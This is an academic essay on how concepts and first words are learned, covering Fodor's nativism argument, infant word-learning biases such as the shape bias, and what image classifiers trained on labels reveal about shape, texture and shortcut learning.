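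Limited memory widens the gap between the concepts a learner's symbols could express and the concepts she has. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) describes a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time. "Not (not red and not shiny)" takes six, not counting the brackets, so this mind can't think it. If the learner groups "not shiny" under a new symbol, "dull", she can think "not (not red and dull)", which takes five. Psychologists call this *chunking*. Fodor set memory limits aside because chunking adds nothing to what a mind with unlimited memory could express, but every actual learner has such limits.

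### Acquiring a concept without a hypothesis

Jerry Samet and Owen Flanagan challenged step 1. People catch flu without testing a hypothesis, and they also learn some things without testing one, such as an aversion to a food that made them ill. People might acquire concepts this way too, but Samet and Flanagan did not say how.

Margolis and Laurence had sketched a way in 2002 for a child to learn the concept of a dog without testing a definition of "dog". A child who is inclined to group things by shape sees her first dog and forms a new mental symbol for things of that shape. She also tends to assume that animals of one kind share a hidden nature, so she comes to apply the symbol to whatever has the same nature as the dog, even if it looks odd. Margolis and Laurence regarded this as an example of a strategy, not a finished theory. The child still starts with a respect of similarity, *R*,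 which her inclination to use shape supplies, and the examples then determine which shape.

Sterelny, in *Fodor's nativism*, likewise rejects the choice between acquiring concepts by confirming definitions and merely having them triggered. He agrees with Fodor that people rarely acquire concepts by confirming definitions, but says that the experience that leads to a concept is not arbitrary and that the mind processes it. *Are most of our concepts innate?* adds that a concept may have no parts at one level of explanation but depend on acquired conditions at a lower level.

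Fodor could reply that all this is still hypothesis testing. Rule and Piantadosi take that view of one kind of learning, in which experience sets switches present from birth, and of training a neural network, which changes its weights but not the range of weights it could have. But if "hypothesis" covers any possible setting of a mechanism, step 3 is unsupported, because a circuit can enter a setting in which it responds to green or triangular things without having used the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR beforehand. If "hypothesis" means a thought the learner entertains, step 3 is plausible, but step 1 is probably false of infants.

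### Carey's child counts to five

The American psychologist Susan Carey has worked out the most detailed example of a child building something new, which she calls "Quinian bootstrapping". It concerns the first number words:

1. The child learns to recite "one, two, three, four, five" as she might learn a nursery rhyme. The words are placeholders. She knows their order, but not what they mean.
2. She learns to apply "one" to single things and then, over many months, "two", "three" and sometimes "four" to sets of the right size. She does this by matching the things she sees with a remembered set. Since she can keep track of only three or four separate things at once, she can't learn "five" in the same way.
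3. She notices that the words she now understands are also the first words of the rhyme.
4. She notices that moving on by one word goes with adding one thing to the set.
5. She extends the pattern. "Five" comes after "four", so it applies to sets with one more thing than a set of four.

Children learn the numerals before they can count, as Geach would have expected. The child has a word before she has the concept, and the word's position in the counting rhyme helps her acquire the concept. Wittgenstein claimed that a learner needs a place for a new word. The earlier words in the rhyme make a place for "five", but they meant nothing to her when she learned them, so she did not need definitions of them.

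Lance Rips and his colleagues objected that the child's evidence fits the natural numbers no better than it fits a system that loops, as the hours on a clock return to one after twelve. To choose the natural numbers, she must already expect that every number has a successor and that the sequence never loops. But that expectation is most of what she was supposed to be learning, so the explanation looks circular.

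Carey answers that she is explaining only how a child works out what the words in the child's own short list mean. A four-year-old can understand "five" before finding out that the numbers never end. Carey's defenders add that the clock-like system is the same sort of rival as "grue". Children do not consider it, and anyone who explains induction has to explain why.

This answer seems right about "five", but the child also needs much that she did not learn from the rhyme. She has to compare two sequences and notice that "next word" corresponds to "one more thing" rather than, say, "bigger heap". Rule and Piantadosi complain that Carey does not specify which analogies are possible, so it is hard to judge how much the child adds to them. Georges Rey argued in 2014 that children could express the number concepts all along, and that bootstrapping only makes them available for use. Carey replied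 that if "possessing" a concept means having the potential to develop it, even the most extreme opponent of innate concepts can agree that children possess them all.

### Where Rule and Piantadosi think Fodor goes wrong

Rule and Piantadosi find a different mistake in each version of Fodor's argument. They think the 1975 version wrongly treats acquiring a concept as increasing what the mind can express. A *universal* computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, so adding a part to it can't expand what it can compute. Rule and Piantadosi argue that people are universal too, because they can learn to run and reason about such machines. If concepts are computations, a human mind can express all of them from the start, so acquiring one must be something other than becoming able to express more.

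On this view, Fodor's weak conclusion is true but does not matter. But the evidence comes from educated people who learned about these machines after years of acquiring other concepts, so it does not show that a newborn has the same range.

Against the 1981 version, they argue that a concept can have parts that are not concepts, just as a text file is made of bits rather than smaller text files. In a system called Rule 110, eight simple rules determine whether each square in a row turns black or white, based on its own colour and that of its two neighbours. These rules can perform any computation, given the right starting row. DOG might likewise consist of many simple operations that have no names in English. The argument doesn't identify these parts, but it removes Fodor's reason for thinking that word-sized concepts are innate, because the failure to define "paint" in other words shows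 only that the concept has no parts that speakers can name.

Rule and Piantadosi concede that none of this touches the 2008 version, which applies to combined concepts too. They answer it by denying that a mind either has a concept or lacks it. If *T* is the total information needed to specify a concept, and *R* is how much of it the learner must still get from outside (this *R* is a quantity, not Kotarbińska's respect), then

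degree of possession = *T* − *R*.

They illustrate this with word processors. Specifying the text of *The Hobbit* takes about 587,000 bits, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no answer. An ordinary word processor can display the whole book, but only if somebody types it in, so it possesses almost none of it. A program with a button for the whole book possesses nearly all of it. If the program has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, the user needs only 57 bits to press them in the right order. With a button for each of the 4,850 sentences, the user needs about 52,400 bits. (The paper gives 36,316, which is the answer in natural logarithms.)

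The same measure applies to the learner with 256 possible concepts. If she considers them equally likely, she needs 8 bits to pick out "red and shiny". The four labelled examples leave 16 concepts, so she needs 4 more bits. Rule and Piantadosi would say that she has gone from not possessing the concept at all to half possessing it, and that she acquires it through what Fodor dismissed as belief fixation.

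But by this measure she also half possesses the other 15 concepts that fit the examples. The number measures how close she is to a concept somebody else has chosen, and doesn't identify which concept she has. It also doesn't capture what makes a concept *about* something. Oscar and his double on Twin Earth could carry out identical computations while one thought about H2O and the other about XYZ. As an answer to Fodor, the proposal works mainly by showing that he gains little from saying that a learner "has" whatever she could in principle put together.

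### What a pointing teacher still cannot supply

Fodor's weak conclusion still holds for ostensive learning, in the sense that examples can only lead a learner to a concept she has some means of forming. Her means may change as she learns, through chunking or a list of placeholder words, but she cannot get the first of them from examples. The operations that generate the hypothesis class matter more here than its size, because a few operations can generate an enormous class.

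Fodor's strong conclusion fails. A child who learns "red" from a tomato and a bus needs eyes that respond to hue and some way to connect that response with the word. Fodor gives no good reason to count either as the concept RED. If Sellars is right that she has no concepts before she has language, she can't be testing hypotheses made of concepts when she learns her first words, so step 1 of Fodor's argument is false of her. If Sellars is wrong, she may already have some concepts, but they could be few and quite unlike the ones her parents are trying to teach her.

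## How children learn their first general words

Babies sort things into groups long before they can talk. They look longer at what seems new than at what they are used to, so psychologists can study how they group things by timing their looks. In 1976 Marc Bornstein and his colleagues showed four-month-olds one colour until the babies lost interest, then changed it. The babies looked longer if adults would call the new colour by a different name than if they would call it by the same name, even when both new colours were equally far from the first in wavelength. In 1993 Paul Quinn and his colleagues showed three- and four-month-olds pictures of cats. Afterwards the babies looked longer at a picture of a dog than at a picture of a cat they had never seen.

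This fits Quine's idea of an innate spacing of qualities. But it is evidence for a prior general term only in the weakest sense of "general term", a disposition to react to certain things in the same way. A baby who is bored with cats may be reacting to the look of their faces, without any idea of what a cat is.

Babies also pick out bodies. Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke (1983) moved a rod back and forth behind a block, so that four-month-olds saw only its two ends. When the block was gone, the babies looked longer at two short rods than at one long rod, which suggests they had taken the ends to belong to one thing. Telling bodies apart by kind seems to come later. In an experiment by Fei Xu and Susan Carey (1996), one toy came out from behind a screen and went back, and then a different toy came out on the other side. Twelve-month-olds looked longer if the screen dropped to reveal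 a single toy, as if they expected two, but ten-month-olds did not. Xu found in 2002 that even nine-month-olds expected two toys if they heard a different word for each.

A one-year-old therefore seems to have something like a wordless concept of what counts as one toy of a kind, which Quine thought she could get only by learning words like "same" and "another". Xu's later result fits Quine's view better, because it suggests that hearing words helps babies form such concepts, even when they don't yet understand the words.

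### What a new word makes children look for

Children often group things in ways that would mislead them about what words mean. Ellen Markman and Jean Hutchinson (1984) showed four- and five-year-olds a picture of something, such as a cow, and asked them to find another one. The children could choose something of the same general kind, such as a pig, or something related to the cow in another way, such as milk. They chose the picture of the same kind only about 25 per cent of the time. When the experimenter gave the first picture a made-up name and asked for another thing with that name, they chose it about 65 per cent of the time. Two- and three-year-olds had an easier choice, because one picture showed a thing of the same everyday kind as the first. A made-up name raised their choices of that picture from 59 to 83 per cent.

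Markman called children's expectation that a word applies to things of one kind, and not to things that merely occur together, the *taxonomic assumption*. The cow and the choices were the same with or without the name, so hearing a word was enough to change how the children compared them. They could only do this if they could already think of cows and pigs as alike, so the finding is evidence that they had a prior concept, but it does not show that they needed the word "animal".

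Markman and Gwyn Wachtel (1988) studied two more biases. The *whole-object* bias leads a child to take a new word as the name of a whole thing rather than one of its parts, its colour or its material. *Mutual exclusivity* leads her to avoid a second name for something she can already name. In one task, three-year-olds saw a familiar object next to an unfamiliar one and usually picked the unfamiliar one when they heard a made-up name. To test the two biases against each other, the researchers also taught three- and four-year-olds a word while showing them an object with a noticeable part. Children who had no name for the object usually took the word to mean the whole object, but those who already knew a name for it were more likely to think the word meant the part.

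Psychologists agree that children tend to apply a new word to something they can't already name, but not on why. A child may be drawn to whatever is new, or she may reason that a speaker who wanted the cup would have said "cup". Either way, this tendency, called mutual exclusivity, depends on a word she already understands, so it can't help with her first word. It does help her later to get past the whole-object bias and learn words for parts.

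The *shape bias* is the most direct answer to the question about *R*. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones (1988) showed a roughly U-shaped wooden object to two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults, and called it "a dax". They asked which of several other objects were daxes. The children accepted objects of the same shape, even if these differed greatly in size or material. Shape mattered less when the researchers asked about similarity without using a name, and the bias was stronger at three than at two.

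These tests are easier than learning words in real life. As *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out, the objects are simple and the right answer has exactly the same shape as the dax. A child only needs to know that shape counts and attend to it; she doesn't have to see what an armchair and a bar stool have in common. The early tests probably also exaggerated how much shape counts. When an experimenter shows preschoolers what an object does, and this explains why it is built the way it is, they will often apply its name to a differently shaped object that does the same thing.

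Two-year-olds seem to know that shape is the wrong guide to the meaning of "mud". In her thesis, *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings* (1987), Nancy Soja proposed that a child who hears a new word for a solid object first takes it to mean that kind of object, while a child who hears a new word for something like sand takes it to mean that kind of substance. The children she tested made this distinction whether or not the grammar of the sentence marked it. They did not have to master "an apple" and "some water" before they could treat apples and water differently, so her result supports the view that children have the concepts of object and substance before they learn the words that mark the difference.

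A child can't tell from any of these biases whether "horse" means horses or mammals. Psychologists call the level of everyday words like "dog", between "poodle" and "animal", the basic level. A bias towards it would help, but *Children's hypotheses about word meanings* reports that three- and four-year-olds showed no such bias, except when they could translate the new word into a basic-level word they already knew. Adults help by calling the dog on the lawn "dog" or "Prince", less often "boxer", and almost never "quadruped". A child who thinks that "dog" means any four-legged animal will soon hear people call other such animals "cat" and "horse", and mutual exclusivity gives her a reason to narrow "dog" down.

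### Teaching toddlers a bias

Children might be born with the shape bias, or they might learn it from the names they are taught. Most everyday objects that share an English name have similar shapes, so a child who learned enough of these names could notice the pattern and expect it to continue. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, tested this by exposing toddlers to the pattern before they would normally have noticed it.

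Sixteen children aged about 17 months took part, and the researchers randomly chose eight for training. Once a week for seven weeks, each of the eight played with four pairs of toys called wifs, zups, daxes and lugs. The two zups had the same shape but differed in everything else, such as colour and texture. The experimenter named each toy at least ten times in a session. She also brought out a toy with a different shape that matched one zup in colour and the other in texture, said "that's not a zup", and put it away.

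In the eighth week the experimenter held up one of the zups and asked for another, offering three new toys, one matching it only in shape, one only in colour and one only in texture. The trained children chose the toy of the same shape 88 per cent of the time and the untrained children 36 per cent, where guessing would give 33. In the ninth week she repeated the test with toys and names that were new to all the children. The trained children still chose by shape 70 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the others, so they had learned something about names in general from their training with eight toys.

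The trained children also learned more names for objects at home, gaining an average of 41 over about eight weeks, by their parents' count, compared with 14 for the untrained children. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they gained.

Parents who knew that their child was in a word-learning experiment might have named more things at home, so Smith and colleagues ran a second experiment with 24 toddlers in three groups of eight. One group received the same training as in the first experiment, with one session fewer, and chose by shape 65 per cent of the time when they heard new names for new toys. Another group learned two names for toys that matched in colour and two for toys that matched in texture. They learned which feature went with each name but showed no preference when they heard new names. Their parents had heard as much naming as the first group's parents, but these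 children's vocabulary growth did not speed up as the first group's did.

The third group played with the pairs that matched in shape, but the experimenter did not name them during play. When she later named these toys, the children extended the names by shape 62 per cent of the time, so they had noticed how the pairs were alike. With new toys, they chose by shape only 32 per cent of the time. The names seem to have led the first group to expect that other words would also apply to things of the same shape.

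This result is strong evidence that examples can teach a learner what to look for in further examples, although eight children is a small group. The vocabulary effect is harder to accept, because each child played for less than two and a half hours in the first experiment and parents counted the words. The paper's second experiment replicated both effects.

Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the Shape of Things*, used nearly the same method to teach infants that an object's name goes with its function. Objects called kivs, for example, all cut Play-Doh but differed in shape and colour. Twelve 17-month-olds had the training, and twelve others played with the same objects without hearing their names or seeing their functions. In a test with new names, the experimenter showed both groups what the objects did. The trained infants chose the object with the same function 58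 per cent of the time. The others did so 40 per cent of the time, which was not reliably above chance.

This training had no detectable effect on vocabulary. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues suggest that a preference for function may have helped no more than the preference for shape that their untrained infants already had, since objects such as spoons have both a typical shape and a typical use. Their study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the earlier vocabulary effect. They report that an earlier attempt to teach infants a preference for material failed, and conclude that infants acquire a preference only if their experience strongly supports it.

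Evidence from outside the training studies supports the same conclusion. *Beyond modeling abstractions* describes research that followed children over time and found that their attention to shape grew with the number of nouns they knew. Still, children can learn words without a strong shape bias. *Investigating the shape bias in typically developing children* reports that typically developing children showed the bias from 20 months, while a group of autistic children did not show it on average even at 54 months. The autistic children varied a good deal, and those with larger vocabularies had a stronger bias.

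A toddler can learn to apply names by shape without having a word for shape. But she could hardly learn this unless she could already respond to shape separately from colour. Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that children need this ability first, but leave it open because computer simulations have shown that learning categories can, in principle, split an undivided sense of similarity into separate features. If children learn this way, names may help create the distinctions between features that a teacher relies on. Otherwise, training only changes how much weight a child gives to features she could already tell apart.

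### How four pairs of toys can reveal what matters

Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum (2007) explained such learning with a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, in which a learner draws conclusions about each category and about categories in general at the same time. They took the idea from Nelson Goodman. Suppose you draw marbles from several bags and find that the marbles in each bag are all one colour, but the colour differs from bag to bag. If the first marble from a new bag is green, you will expect the rest to be green. You have learned that bags are uniform in colour, which Goodman called an *overhypothesis*.

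For names, the learner has to work out how much things with the same name vary in each feature. The model represents this with a number, α, for each feature. If α for shape is small, nearly all zups have one shape. If it is large, zups vary in shape about as much as toys in general. When toys come in four equally common shapes, the probability that a second zup will have the same shape as the first is

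(1 + α/4) / (1 + α).

This is 93 per cent if α is 0.1, and 32 per cent if α is 10. For simplicity, suppose a learner considers only these two values and thinks them equally likely. She sees Smith and colleagues' four pairs of toys, and the toys in each pair match in shape but not in colour. Each pair favours the small α for shape by 0.93 to 0.32, or about 2.9 to 1, so the four together favour it by about 74 to 1. If there are also four equally common colours, each pair favours the large α for colour by 10 to 1, and the four together favour it by 10,000 to 1.

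She then sees one new toy, called a "veet". She should now be about 92 per cent sure that the next veet will have the same shape, but only 32 per cent sure that it will have the same colour. Before she saw any pairs, she would have been 63 per cent sure of each. From four categories, she can make a good guess about *R* for a word she has heard once.

The full model works on the same principle, but it takes every value of α into account and also learns how common each shape and colour is. It turns part of the bootstrap problem into ordinary learning from examples, but it still needs an initial bias, consisting of a list of features and some expectation about how they vary. The features need not be words or even concepts. A model of toddlers must also give names a special role, because toddlers who played with matching pairs without hearing names did not apply the lesson to new names.

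### Finding a word's referent over many scenes

The experimenter in these studies held up the thing she was naming, but outside a laboratory a child may hear several words while looking at several things. Chen Yu and Linda Smith (2007) showed adults up to four unfamiliar objects at a time and played the same number of made-up words, without indicating which word went with which object. A word's object was always in view when they heard the word, while the other objects changed. Even with four words and four objects at a time, the adults learned about half of 18 pairs in a few minutes, compared with the quarter they would have got right on the test by guessing. Smith and Yu (2008) did something similar with 12- and 14-month-olds, using two words and two objects at a time. When the infants later heard one of the words, they looked longer at the right object than at the wrong one.

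Psychologists call this *cross-situational learning*. Learners might keep a tally of everything that was present with each word. John Trueswell and his colleagues (2013) argued instead that learners make one guess, keep it if it fits the next scene and otherwise guess again. They found that adults who had guessed wrongly did no better than chance the next time they heard the word, although the right object had been in view both times and a tally would have shown this. Infants who learn the words in Yu and Smith's task also look at the objects differently from those who do not, so learners may not all use the same method.

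The dispute has limited bearing on the bootstrap problem. Both methods need a supply of candidate meanings, and in earlier mathematical work by Richard Blythe and two colleagues, methods that remember less took longer but could learn the same things. In most of the experiments, a word goes with the same picture every time, so they show how a learner might find out which thing a word goes with, but not how the learner might find out what else it applies to.

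Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, asked whether a learner could learn a word that has infinitely many candidate meanings. Each time their imagined child hears "horse", the right meaning comes to mind, along with various wrong ones. She drops any meaning that ever fails to come to mind. If a wrong meaning comes to mind with probability *a* each time, independently of the other wrong meanings, it remains a candidate after *t* hearings with probability *a*^t. This probability shrinks towards zero if *a* is less than 1, but the sum of these probabilities over infinitely many wrong meanings may not. Blythe and colleagues proved that the child is sure to learn the word in a finite time only if that sum also shrinks to zero.

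It does so even when the child hardly prefers some meanings to others. In one example, the strongest rival comes to mind at 99 per cent of hearings, and the *m*th strongest does so with probability 0.99 × *m*^(−0.01). The millionth rival still comes to mind 86 per cent of the time, and the child thinks of infinitely many meanings on average at each hearing, which no real child could do. After about 460 hearings, 99 per cent of such learners would still have only the right meaning left. The strongest rival largely determines how long this takes, because by the time a slow learner rules it out, she has usually ruled out the others. If the probabilities fall off even more slowly, she may never finish, but in one such example this would matter only with more than a billion billion rivals.

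The result depends on what it means for a rival meaning to "come to mind". No scene counts against Quine's "rabbit part", and the child in the model drops it only because one day it doesn't occur to her. If it always occurred to her along with "rabbit", she could never decide between them. Blythe and colleagues accept this, and think that Quine was worried about such pairs more than about the number of meanings. On their view, the child has to find some meanings more plausible than others from the start, and their proof shows that this preference is necessary but can be very weak. It could be a disposition or a concept, since the proof holds for any source of plausibility.

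They also show that a child can learn a word even if the right meaning occurs to the child less than half the time, as long as it does so more often than any other meaning. For this case they imagine a child who keeps one guess and, when it fails, switches to whichever meaning in the current scene has come up most often so far. The right meaning is likely to be the most plausible one because languages pass from one generation of learners to the next. If learners could not work out what a word meant, they would give it another meaning, so the words that survive tend to suit the people who learn them.

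### What speakers and sentences add

A speaker's gaze makes some meanings of a new word more plausible than others. At ten months, infants tend to connect a new word with the most interesting object in front of them, even if the speaker is looking at a dull one. Dare Baldwin (1991) tested infants of 16 to 19 months by naming a toy in a bucket while they were looking at a different toy. The infants looked up to see where she was looking and did not take the word to name their own toy. By 18 months, they correctly connected the word with the toy in the bucket.

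A speaker's gaze does not always show which object a word refers to. Michael Tomasello and Michelle Barton (1994) had an adult tell two-year-olds that she was going to find "the toma". She took out one object, frowned and put it back, then took out another and looked delighted. The children learned that the second object was the toma, although they had seen the first right after hearing the word. This is good evidence for Engelland's claim that young children learn words from what adults are trying to do. But, as with the mother who reaches for a cup, the children could not tell from which object the adult wanted whether another toma must have the same shape, colour or use.

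The rest of the sentence can supply *R*. Roger Brown (1957) showed children of three to five a picture and asked them about "a sib", "any sib" or "sibbing". More than half the time, they took the word to mean an object, a substance or an action, respectively. In an experiment by Alexis Wellwood, Annie Gagliardi and Jeffrey Lidz (2016), four-year-olds heard either "gleebest of the cows are by the barn" or "the gleebest cows are by the barn". Those who heard the first took "gleebest" to be about the number of cows, meaning something like "most", and those who heard the second took it to be about how the cows looked, meaning something like "spotty".

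Lila Gleitman called this kind of learning *syntactic bootstrapping*, and thought it especially important for verbs. In 1990 Letitia Naigles showed two-year-olds a video of a duck pushing a rabbit into a squat while both animals waved an arm. Some children heard "the duck is kradding the rabbit", and others heard "the rabbit and the duck are kradding". When asked to find "kradding", the first group looked at a video of pushing and the second at one of arm-waving. Adults need such help too. When adults watched silent videos of mothers playing with infants and guessed which word the mother had said at a given moment, they did much worse with verbs than with nouns. They improved when they saw the sentence, even if all its other content words were nonsense.

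A learner plausibly relies on earlier words to learn these later ones. Naigles's two-year-olds had to recognise "duck" and "rabbit", and Wellwood's four-year-olds had to know how "of the" affects the word before it. But to connect a sentence to a scene, a child must also expect a sentence with two nouns to describe an event with two participants. Supporters of syntactic bootstrapping generally think that this link between grammar and meaning is innate.

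## What networks learn from labels when they start with no words

It is hard to tell how much of this a child is born with, because every child has been learning for months before anyone can test her. The designers of an artificial neural network, by contrast, choose its starting state and can list everything they put into it. If a network that starts without words learns from labels to sort photographs, *R* must come from something on that list or from the labelled photographs.

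### How a classifier learns from a label

A digital photograph is a list of numbers that record how much red, green and blue light there is at each point. An image classifier uses layers of simple units to turn this list into one score for each label it can give. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The weights start as random numbers.

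The program then converts the scores from the last layer into probabilities that add up to one. If z_k is the score for label *k*, the probability of that label is

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …),

with one term below the line for every label. Suppose the labels are "tomato", "bus" and "apple", and an untrained network gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for a photograph of a tomato. The usual measure of error is −ln *p* for the correct label, which here is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. A probability of 1 for "tomato" would make the error zero.

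A training program calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The slope of the error with respect to each label's score is that label's probability, minus 1 if the label is correct. The slopes here are −0.8 for "tomato", 0.5 for "bus" and 0.3 for the third label, so the shift raises the score for "tomato" and lowers the other two, especially "bus". If the probability of "tomato" rises to 0.25, the error falls to 1.39. After many passes through thousands of labelled photographs, the network usually labels new ones correctly too.

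Nothing in an untrained network's random weights corresponds to "tomato", "red" or "fruit". The label is only a position in a list, and training would work just as well if the designers swapped the positions of "tomato" and "bus". The network therefore starts with neither words nor concepts, though it does have a general term in the weakest sense, since even random weights give similar scores to nearly identical photographs.

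But the designers choose the labels before the network sees its first photograph. ImageNet, a photo collection that researchers have used for many of these experiments, has 1,000 labels, including "tabby cat", so the network never has to learn whether tabbies should have a separate label.

The people who set up the training have also decided that each photograph gets exactly one label. Since the network's probabilities for the labels add up to one, every photograph of a tomato is also a negative example of "bus" and "apple". This removes the difficulty of learning "horse" from horses alone. If cows have their own label, a network that labels every mammal "horse" will make errors, and training will correct them. But ordinary words don't follow the one-label rule, because a horse is also a mammal, and it may be standing in front of a bus.

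The third contribution is the architecture, meaning how the units are connected. A *convolutional* network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, to every part of the picture, so a curved red edge produces the same response in the top left corner as in the bottom right. Pooling then keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, so small shifts matter less. The designers have in effect ruled out position as the respect in which examples of a label are alike.

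Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, wanted a convolutional network with no initial preference for shape. When texture was drawn onto the coloured picture in the normal way, the network already favoured shape before training, while its weights were still random. To avoid this, they had to feed it texture separately from colour.

### Whether labelling is ostension

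Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, calls training a network on labelled objects "an ostensive approach par excellence". The description fits Kotarbińska's formula well, because the people who label the photographs supply a word and examples of it but leave out *R* and *D*. They also leave out nearly everything that helps a child, such as someone reaching for the tomato, looking at it or using its name in a sentence.

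The network's task is easier than a child's in another way. Someone who hears "red" for the first time may wonder whether it is a name, a number or an order. The classifier can only treat it as one of a fixed list of answers to the same question. Its last layer therefore gives the word a place, which Wittgenstein thought a learner needs. By his distinction, training it this way is ostensive teaching rather than ostensive definition, because the network cannot ask what anything is called.

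Demichelis also calls training by correction ostensive, and even training without labels, because people choose the data and reject any system whose results make no sense to them. That seems to stretch "ostensive" to cover every way of making a network useful, even when there are no labels and so nobody has yet connected a word with anything.

He also compares the classifier with Quine's linguist. In one case he cites, all the wolves in the training photographs were standing in snow, and the network learned to treat snow as the sign of a wolf. In another, a system asked to picture a dumbbell added a human arm, because every dumbbell in its training photographs was held by one. Demichelis calls this difficulty the inscrutability of reference. But a single photograph of a wolf on grass counts against "snow". Unlike the case of Quine's rabbit parts, this is ordinary underdetermination, and better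 examples would have helped.

Demichelis concludes that it is probably hopeless to ask why a network calls one thing a cat and another a dog, because no rule governs how anyone applies a word. Looking for a complete rule in the weights may well be hopeless, but researchers can still test a network the way psychologists test toddlers, to find out which kind of similarity it relies on.

### Shape, colour and texture

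In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested whether Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, matches objects by shape or by colour. They gave it a picture of one object, such as a silver tuning fork, along with a picture that matched it in shape (a black tuning fork) and one that matched it in colour (a silver guitar capo). They then checked which match produced activity closer to the first picture's in the network's second-to-last layer. The shape match was closer 68 per cent of the time with pictures of objects from Linda Smith's experiments on children, and 97 per cent of the time with pictures the researchers found online.

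They also trained 15 copies of the network from different random weights. All 15 classified ImageNet photographs about equally well, but on the psychologists' pictures their preference for shape averaged 63 per cent, with a standard deviation of five points. Within a single copy, this preference rose and fell during training. The copies had the same labels, photographs and architecture, so how much each one relied on shape depended partly on its random starting weights. Ritter and colleagues warn that anyone building a fruit classifier on such a network should be careful, because colour often matters more than shape for fruit.

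A toddler acquires the shape bias from far fewer names than ImageNet contains. To test whether a network could also learn it from few names, Feinman and Lake imitated the experiment in which Smith and colleagues taught toddlers four names, each for a pair of toys. In Feinman and Lake's simplest version, each object was a string of 60 ones and zeros, with 20 digits each for shape, colour and texture. Objects with the same name had the same shape digits. Before training, a small network matched new objects by shape 35 per cent of the time, by colour 33 per cent and by texture 32 per cent. After training on three examples of each of four names, it matched by shape 80 per cent of the time, although the test shapes, colours and textures were all new to it.

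"Shape" was only the researchers' name for 20 of the digits, and only the labels distinguished them from the others. The labels taught the learner which property would matter for later words. When Feinman and Lake used pictures of coloured polygons instead, a convolutional network needed six examples of each of eight names to reach 75 per cent. When the names went with colour, three examples of each of two names were enough to give it a colour bias. One pixel can reveal a colour, whereas a shape is spread over many.

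The polygons also bear on whether a learner must be able to separate shape from colour before names can direct attention to one of them, a question Smith and colleagues left open. In these pictures the same pixel values carry both, and no unit responds to shape alone at the start. The network still came to rely on shape, so learning names can help produce the separation. However, the network had a head start from convolution and went through its examples 400 times.

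Ritter and colleagues had tested shape only against colour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested it against texture. They altered photographs so that, for instance, a cat kept its outline but had an elephant's skin, and had people and networks sort the images into 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96 per cent of people's matched the shape, compared with 17 to 43 per cent for four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. This is consistent with the earlier result, since a network can give shape more weight than colour and texture more weight than either.

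Training on ImageNet does little to make a network rely on shape rather than texture. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects, still had the right label among its five best guesses for 70 per cent of the photographs. To stop texture from predicting the label, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A standard network called ResNet-50 went by shape 22 per cent of the time after training on the original photographs and 81 per cent of the time after training on the repainted ones. The labels were the same in both cases, so the network's *R* changed because different features went along with each label.

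Researchers call texture or snow a *shortcut* when it predicts the training labels but fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) traces the problem through several fields. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn the easiest features that produce correct labels, and more data helps little if the new pictures have the same kind of background. But the labels alone don't make fur a worse meaning for "cat" than the animal's shape. People call fur a shortcut because they already know which feature they meant.

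Some later image classifiers rely more on shape than the convolutional networks of that period did. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that ViT-22B, a network with 22 billion weights, classified conflicting pictures of this kind by shape 87 per cent of the time. The next year Paul Gavrikov and colleagues found that models which join an image network to a language model often favour shape more than the image network does by itself, and that written instructions can shift the preference. Such an instruction states *R* in words, so a network that has no words cannot use it. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) proposes strengthening the shape bias of convolutional networks by spacing out the positions that pooling compares.

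### Buckner's defence of Locke

Abstractionism, the theory that Geach attacked, led John Locke to a general idea of a triangle that is not equilateral, isosceles or scalene, yet is all of these at once. His critics replied that nobody can form such an idea. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that convolutional networks show how a physical system could form one. Filters detect features, pooling discards small differences in where they are, and later layers repeat both steps on the results. By the last layers, triangles of different sizes and in different positions produce similar activity, which is not a picture of any one triangle. Buckner calls this "transformational abstraction". He accepts that the architecture is built in, but regards it as a general-purpose ability rather than a stock of innate ideas.

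This answers the charge that Locke's theory relies on magic, but the theory it defends may not be Locke's. On his account, a person first finds what several things have in common and then names it. In a classifier, the names come first and determine which differences the network discards. Feinman and Lake's network, given the same kind of polygons in both cases, learned to ignore colour when the polygons were named by shape and to rely on colour when they were named by colour.

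Geach's objection that a red tomato has no feature besides its redness that makes it coloured leads to the same conclusion. A network that allows two labels per picture could still learn both "red" and "coloured", because a blue plate is a negative example of the first and a positive example of the second. But it would separate the terms by the contrast between labelled examples rather than by attention to a shared feature.

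Buckner could point to networks that learn to group pictures without labels. Designers often train these networks to give similar outputs for two different crops of one photograph. This kind of learning is closer to Locke's account, since the grouping comes before any name. The designers still decide which differences shouldn't count when they choose how to alter the photograph.

### One child's sights and sounds

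A toddler rarely gets one clean label per scene. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines what a network can learn from more realistic input, using 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The data consisted of video frames and transcripts of what people said at the same moments, with no list of labels.

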